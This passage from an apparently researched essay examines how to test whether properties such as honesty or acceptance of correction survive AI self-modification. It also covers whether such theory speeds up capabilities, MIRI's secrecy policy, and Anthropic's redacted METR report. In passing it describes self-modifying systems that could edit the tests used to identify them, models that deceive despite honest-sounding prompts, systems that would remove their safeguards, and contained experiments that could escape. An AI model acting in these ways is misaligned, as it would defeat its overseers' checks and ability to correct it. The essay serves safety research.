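Suppose a system has gone through 300 modifications without losing a property. If each modification has an independent chance *p* of destroying the property, the probability of this record is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 1%. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore consistent with a failure chance of about 1% per modification, a rate at which most lineages would lose the property within 100 modifications.

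For a long record of *n* clean steps, the highest chance of failure it allows is roughly 3/*n*:

| Steps without failure | Highest chance of failure per step (95% confidence) | Chance of failure over the next 1,000 steps at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | practically certain |
| 300 | 1% | practically certain |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 0.1% |

It is even harder to test whether the chance of failure falls as quickly as Bukatin requires. If it starts at 1% and falls with the square of the number of steps, it should be one in a million at step 100. Confirming this directly would take about three million lineages that all reached step 100.

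These figures assume that the tests catch every failure. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Small but Mighty* that the tests supplied with software projects rejected only 25.3% of rewrites that changed the software's behavior. If tests catch only a quarter of failures, the chance of failure could still be about 4% per step after 300 clean steps. The test suites they developed rejected 59.9%, which would lower that chance to about 1.7%.

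Steps in the same lineage may also share a hidden flaw, and if they do, each lineage counts as only one observation. One lineage with no failures is compatible with up to 95% of lineages failing, and three are compatible with up to 63%. Chen and colleagues found that 73% of the 90 studies they examined reported only one run or did not say how many there were.

One of the few direct tests of whether values persist has the same weakness. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The prompts started empty, and each model could stop at any time. There were 54 runs, three for each combination of model and task. Most had a limit of 20 changes, and one continued for 101. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the changes.

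This shows what the prompts said, but a model whose prompt praises honesty may still deceive people. Many of the lineages were also very short because the models chose to stop. Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so after one to three changes. Stroganov had to leave Gemini-3 Pro out of a later part of the analysis because its provider no longer offered the model. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to repeat an experiment on an earlier version. AI companies have the longest lineages, but they keep much of their data private.

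### Which later systems count?

Researchers have to decide which later systems belong to a lineage before they can follow it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a case in which a company uses a series of overnight updates to retrain a hospital's system for prioritising emergency patients. The system's accuracy remains stable, and the company insists that it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians think it has become a different one and want a full reassessment. Under the EU's AI Act, whether it is the same system has legal consequences.

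If two systems counted as the same only when their weights were identical, every retrained system would be a new one. *Against Coercion* (2026) bases its proposed identity criteria for digital agents on the psychological theory of personal identity, which holds that a person survives change through a continuous, causally connected series of mental characteristics.

 

That theory is harder to use when some of the characteristics match and others differ. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that an agent may keep its memories when developers replace its underlying model, and that the new model may use them differently. Two agents can also share a personality but have different memories. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, likewise favors psychological criteria but treats the problem as difficult.

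*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) ties a system's identity to what it does and how trustworthy it is. If a system becomes less trustworthy, it eventually stops existing and a different one replaces it, though retraining can bring the original back. This makes trustworthiness close to an invariant by definition, but the definition doesn't help a hospital that is still running the untrustworthy program.

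A self-modifying system is also hard to study because it may be able to edit the tests people use to identify it. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) concludes that such a system has an identity only relative to a chosen frame of reference.

Researchers can define an invariant without answering the philosophical question, but they still have to say what they include in the system. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) notes that a neural network, the network together with its training algorithm, and a whole automated development pipeline are three different objects of study. The choice can determine whether a property counts as invariant. Nobody expects a website that a coding agent builds for a customer to share the agent's dispositions. But if the agent writes a helper program and gives it half its work, every version of the agent may keep a property that the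 helper lacks. A sensible rule would count anything that takes over the agent's work or influences its later versions as part of the system.

### Experiments that could create the danger

The most informative experiment would let a capable system improve itself for a long time and record which properties survived, but it could also produce the runaway self-improvement, or "foom", that people fear. Bukatin calls studies of limited self-improving systems in containment "mini-foom", as a reminder that they need safety precautions. He warns that such an experiment could be catastrophic if it escaped its limits or produced techniques that let someone else carelessly start runaway self-improvement.

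He thinks modest, well-contained experiments should be relatively safe if they put little pressure on the system to improve. He advises thinking carefully about whether to start anything more ambitious now or wait for better theory. The safest experiments may also reveal the least, because if a system stays honest but stops improving after a few rounds, that is little evidence that a system that keeps improving would stay honest too.

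Containment removes other sources of change as well. An agent in a sealed laboratory does not meet competitors, earn money or talk to people who want to alter its goals. Bukatin therefore wants researchers to model the surrounding world along with the system. A model can include a dangerous event without causing it. For example, researchers can assume that an agent has discovered a better training method, and no one has to find the method. But any model is simpler than the world, so he does not expect modeling to provide full guarantees.

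### Is the subject neglected?

When Bukatin asked *What is known about invariants in self-modifying systems?*, a commenter agreed that there was "not a ton" and suggested that real agents are too complicated to reason about easily. Bukatin's search turned up little beyond MIRI's work and Yuan's 1995 paper, though by then Everitt and colleagues had proved their theorem about goal preservation, Shao and colleagues had verified self-modifying machine code, and Davis and Myreen had verified Milawa. These researchers worked in separate fields and mostly used other terms, so a search for "invariants" and "self-modifying systems" could easily miss their results.

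Self-modification itself is no longer neglected. Chen and colleagues found 173 papers up to mid-October 2026 whose title or abstract used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of these, 153 had appeared that year, 106 of them since the start of September. They set aside only 16 as purely theoretical. Most of the rest presented systems that improve themselves, and the usual question was whether performance had risen.

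A much smaller group of papers from 2025 and 2026 addresses which properties survive self-modification. Wang and colleagues explicitly call their capacity limit an invariant, and their later work on teachability builds on it. Demski and colleagues study when an agent has no motive to change how it makes decisions. The Lean agents of Li and colleagues keep an exact invariant because a fixed program checks their proofs, while Cai and colleagues limit how much a change may reduce performance. Gumbau Mezquita and Moser and colleagues prove limits on what any general checker can do. Tallam, Sahoo and colleagues, and Stroganov measure drift or persistence, and Roesner and Kohno measure the inheritance of a flaw.

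The theory that would connect these results has therefore been neglected. Pu and colleagues list as an open problem which requirements must stay invariant and which may adapt to new circumstances or to changes that people authorise. They also ask when requirements that each update satisfies on its own will still hold after the updates are combined. For example, one update might let an agent save customers' messages in its memory, and another might let it publish its memory files so that other agents can learn from them. Either update could pass a privacy test alone, but with both, the agent would publish the messages.

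## Would understanding invariants also speed up AI capabilities?

A theory of which changes a system can safely make would help anyone who builds self-improving AI, including people with little interest in safety. Bukatin raised this problem in a comment under *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024), by the LessWrong user Towards Keeperhood. He argued that nobody can deal with rapidly self-modifying populations of AI systems without understanding which properties they conserve. But he thought this understanding would probably also boost capabilities strongly, and he knew of no good way to handle the conflict. One commenter replied that such research "should definitely not be public" and advised him to stop promoting it openly.

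### How a check becomes a boost

Bukatin did not explain how the boost would work. Most likely, a system that can recognise harmful changes can keep improving itself for longer before one of them breaks something and stalls its progress. Suppose each change has a 5% chance of doing irreparable damage. The first failure then comes, on average, at the 20th change. If a check catches nine out of ten harmful changes, the chance falls to 0.5% and the average rises to 200. If each successful change makes the system 1% better at its work, 20 changes make it about 22% better, while 200 make it more than seven times as good.

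A builder can use this advantage to reduce risk or to make more changes. Over 20 changes, the check cuts the chance of at least one failure from 64% to about 10%. But a builder willing to accept the original risk could make 200 changes instead, which brings the chance back up to about 63%. The system would then be far more capable and about as likely to fail as before, and a failure might do more harm.

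The boost is much smaller when failures are easy to undo. Suppose each change takes a day to make and test, and undoing a harmful one takes another week. Without the check, about ten of 200 changes are harmful, and the work takes 270 days. The check lets only one harmful change through, which reduces the total to 207 days.

Real checks also reject some good changes. If this one rejected half of them, the developer would have 95 good changes after 207 days. Progress would be faster without the check, with 190 good changes after 270 days. But if the damage were irreparable, even this strict check would be worth having, because the system would make about 95 good changes before its first failure instead of 19. Knowledge of invariants should therefore raise capabilities most where damage is hard to notice or reverse. A gradual loss of the ability to learn might be damage of this kind, unlike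 most software bugs, which developers can reverse because they keep old versions.

A check can also save time by replacing people. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude already reviews every proposed change to the company's code, and an analysis found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. In the example above, catching a third of the harmful changes would raise the average from 20 changes to 30. A company might stop using human reviewers altogether if it had a check with a mathematical guarantee, but it would then lose whatever protection they gave against problems the guarantee doesn't cover.

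Some experimental evidence suggests that one check can both protect a property and improve results. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, another version of their work on capacity limits, simulated the two acceptance tests they had proposed. Agents without the tests kept changing the set of rules they could learn and did worse and worse on new examples. Agents with the tests accepted a few early changes, then stopped, and ended up with lower error.

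Here the better result came from making fewer changes, so it does not confirm that a check lets a system make more changes. Wang and colleagues also chose the unprotected agents to illustrate the danger, and a developer who monitored error on new examples would probably have stopped those agents too. The Atari experiments by Guo and colleagues are more persuasive, because all six language models did better on average when a hidden audit vetted their changes.

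### Which invariants help whom

A builder who cares only about performance would want some invariants much more than others:

| Property that survives | Who benefits most | Likely effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to learn | any builder | raises it |
| Correct reasoning | any builder | raises it |
| Honesty towards people | developers and users | raises it if developers rely on the system's reports |
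| The system's goals | whoever set them | lets the system work unattended for longer |
| Acceptance of human correction | people who oversee the system | small, and may slow the system down |
| A limit on its share of computing power | everyone else | lowers it |

Goal preservation is as useful to a fraudster as it is to a hospital. It also has commercial value, since a customer who gives an agent a month's work wants the agent to still be doing the same job at the end.

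Acceptance of correction is the best candidate for an invariant that mainly helps safety, but understanding it could also speed up capabilities. Teachability covers learning as well as correction, so a builder could use a method for preserving the ability to learn and leave out the part about correction. Customers also prefer products they can correct, so some builders would want to preserve both for commercial reasons.

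The table can classify only results about particular properties, and much of the theory is more general. Bukatin's answer to the transitivity problem, for example, does not depend on which property is to be preserved, so it works as well for "is good at designing faster successors" as for "accepts correction". A researcher who found a practical way to make any chosen property persist could not restrict the method to safe properties.

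The results that help builders might also arrive first. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, separates when an AI system can trust its successor from when people can trust an AI system. He can imagine researchers completely solving the theory of trust for AI systems with limited computing power without learning much about trust between people and AI, which he regards as the safety problem. He guesses that the theory would mainly cover systems whose values are already fully specified, and nobody knows how to specify human values that way.

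### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work.

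Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained the worry with two comparisons. The first is interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method guarantees that an error is no larger than the user assumed, but it doesn't make any calculation faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. The second is probability theory. Someone can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, but probability was central to discovering the methods the program uses. Soares thought that a successful theory of AI alignment might resemble either, and that it was very hard to predict which.

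Probably only some results on invariants would speed up AI capabilities. A proof that a self-modifying program never overwrites another program's memory is like interval arithmetic in that it makes neither program better at its job. A general account of which changes leave a learner able to learn could suggest new designs for learners, as probability theory did.

Secrecy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Soares reported that he and others had been holding back from ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet considered. They said they could think more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. He also argued that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. Researchers could decide later what to publish and whom to tell.

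He expected the drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get feedback, and researchers elsewhere might waste time rediscovering what it already knew. Outsiders had to wait for one result about invariants. Soares wrote that he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, and that a paper would appear "eventually", since he was spending little time writing papers.

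In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, quotes this verdict and explains that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research from then on. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time, but somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

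This history is weak evidence about whether secrecy was the right policy. The research might have failed just as badly in public. If MIRI did withhold something dangerous, the policy worked, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. The published work offers one small piece of evidence in logical induction, which MIRI had worried might be dangerous and checked before releasing it in 2016. Two years later, Soares observed that machine learning researchers were not using it. That suggests the caution was unnecessary in this case, although he had also warned that it can take five or ten years to see where an idea leads.

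The harm from having few people in the field is easier to see. According to the list of posts in *Tiling Agents*, Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI. By November, he knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on the subject. He also wrote that many results and ideas remained unpublished, and he was looking for collaborators partly to pass them on.

### Trial and error without a theory

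AI companies have come this far without a theory of invariants, which is the first point in the case for open research. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as a cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Soares made a similar point when he announced the policy of secrecy. Evolution produced human intelligence by accumulating small improvements, without any theory to guide the process, so people might reach human-level AI in the same way.

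If developers can manage without the theory, safety researchers need it more than developers do. Trial and error works on failures that people notice and can recover from. The next round of tests will catch a change that makes a program crash or lowers its score, but it may miss one that makes a system less honest, because that change may leave the score the same or even raise it. Demski adds that an AI system that would remove its safeguards if it could is in effect the developers' opponent, because they must never give it the chance. He therefore thinks developers should want safeguards that the system has no motive to remove, even if they don't intend to let it modify itself.

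But trial and error may stop being enough for developers too. Some losses of ability appear only after hundreds of changes, and repeating a large training run to find the cause is expensive. Companies that hit this problem would have good reason to read the literature on invariants. The theory may not be ready for them, since Demski says tiling results are far from yielding practical advice. While that remains true, publishing the theory openly carries little risk of speeding up AI, but the theory also does little for safety.

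The time left before human-level AI also matters. Soares argued that if existing methods were already close to that level, new theory would have little chance to influence capabilities research, and most of its effect would come from applying it directly to existing systems. This argument favors openness more strongly now than it did in 2018, because models already do much of the work of building their successors. It isn't decisive, because the same models could also turn a published idea into working code much faster than people could in 2018.

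### Building self-improving AI despite the risks

Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build self-improving AI. He gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He expects superintelligent AI to bring enormous benefits, such as cures for all diseases, and thinks they outweigh the risks. He believes that somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so people who care about safety should be among those working on it. He also thinks the same methods can make AI safer.

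Clune's belief that self-improving AI is inevitable supports working on its safety, but it is a weaker reason for building it, because the date it arrives still matters. Say researchers need ten years to learn how to preserve a system's safeguards, and self-improving AI would otherwise arrive in 12. If a company brings it forward by three years, it will arrive a year before researchers can preserve those safeguards, unless the company's own safety work saves more than a year. Clune promises that his company will put safety first, but his essay does not estimate how much the company would speed up either safety research or the arrival of self-improving AI.

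His third reason involves his work on methods that automatically search for surprising abilities and weaknesses in AI models. He says that developers can use the findings to repair the models automatically. Such a method could look for properties that a modification had damaged, including ones that nobody had thought to test. It would also be valuable in a self-improvement loop, because a system that finds and repairs its own weaknesses becomes more capable. Safety tools that come out of capabilities research are therefore useful for both safety and capabilities, as theorems about invariants are.

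### What Anthropic withheld

AI companies already treat some knowledge about self-improvement as too useful to share. Anthropic let METR use internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

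When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the full report. In the company's letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, including its estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

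The redactions show that a leading developer thinks evidence about how AI speeds up its research would help its rivals, but not that any of this evidence concerned invariants. White also called the information highly commercially sensitive, and a company would have reason to hide it from competitors even if it posed no danger to anyone else.

The arrangement with METR offers an alternative to publishing everything or nothing. METR saw the evidence, published its main conclusions about risk and disclosed which important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Researchers could handle a worrying result about invariants similarly, by letting a few outside reviewers check the proof and telling the public what the result implies for safety. But other researchers could not build on the result, and everyone else would have to trust the reviewers.

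Limiting how fast systems may change would address the problem without secrecy. White reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to keep people involved in AI development. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the law allowed only 20 changes a year. A builder with the better check could not use it to make 200 changes, so each year's chance of failure would fall from 64% to about 10%. It would be hard to define a single change and to enforce the limit on every developer.

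### How to tell whether a result has raised capabilities

Capabilities are already rising, so a rise after a theorem is published would prove little. A paired comparison like the one Pu and colleagues recommend could give better evidence. One copy of a system would use the developer's ordinary tests and return to an earlier version whenever a change failed them. The other copy would also use a check based on the theorem. If the copy with the extra check scored higher in repeated runs, the theorem would have raised capabilities.

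The researchers should also count how many changes each copy makes before its progress stalls. If the boost works as described here, the copy with the extra check should keep improving for longer. If it instead scores higher after fewer changes, as in the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the gain comes from stopping at the right time.

Outside the laboratory, the clearest sign that understanding invariants speeds up capabilities would be a company that adopts a published check, lets its systems modify themselves for longer without human review, and finds that progress slows when it turns the check off. The company might well keep this finding private, so the experiment should also measure safety. If both copies become equally capable, but the one with the extra check leaks less private data and still accepts correction, the result resembles interval arithmetic and researchers have little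 reason to keep it secret.
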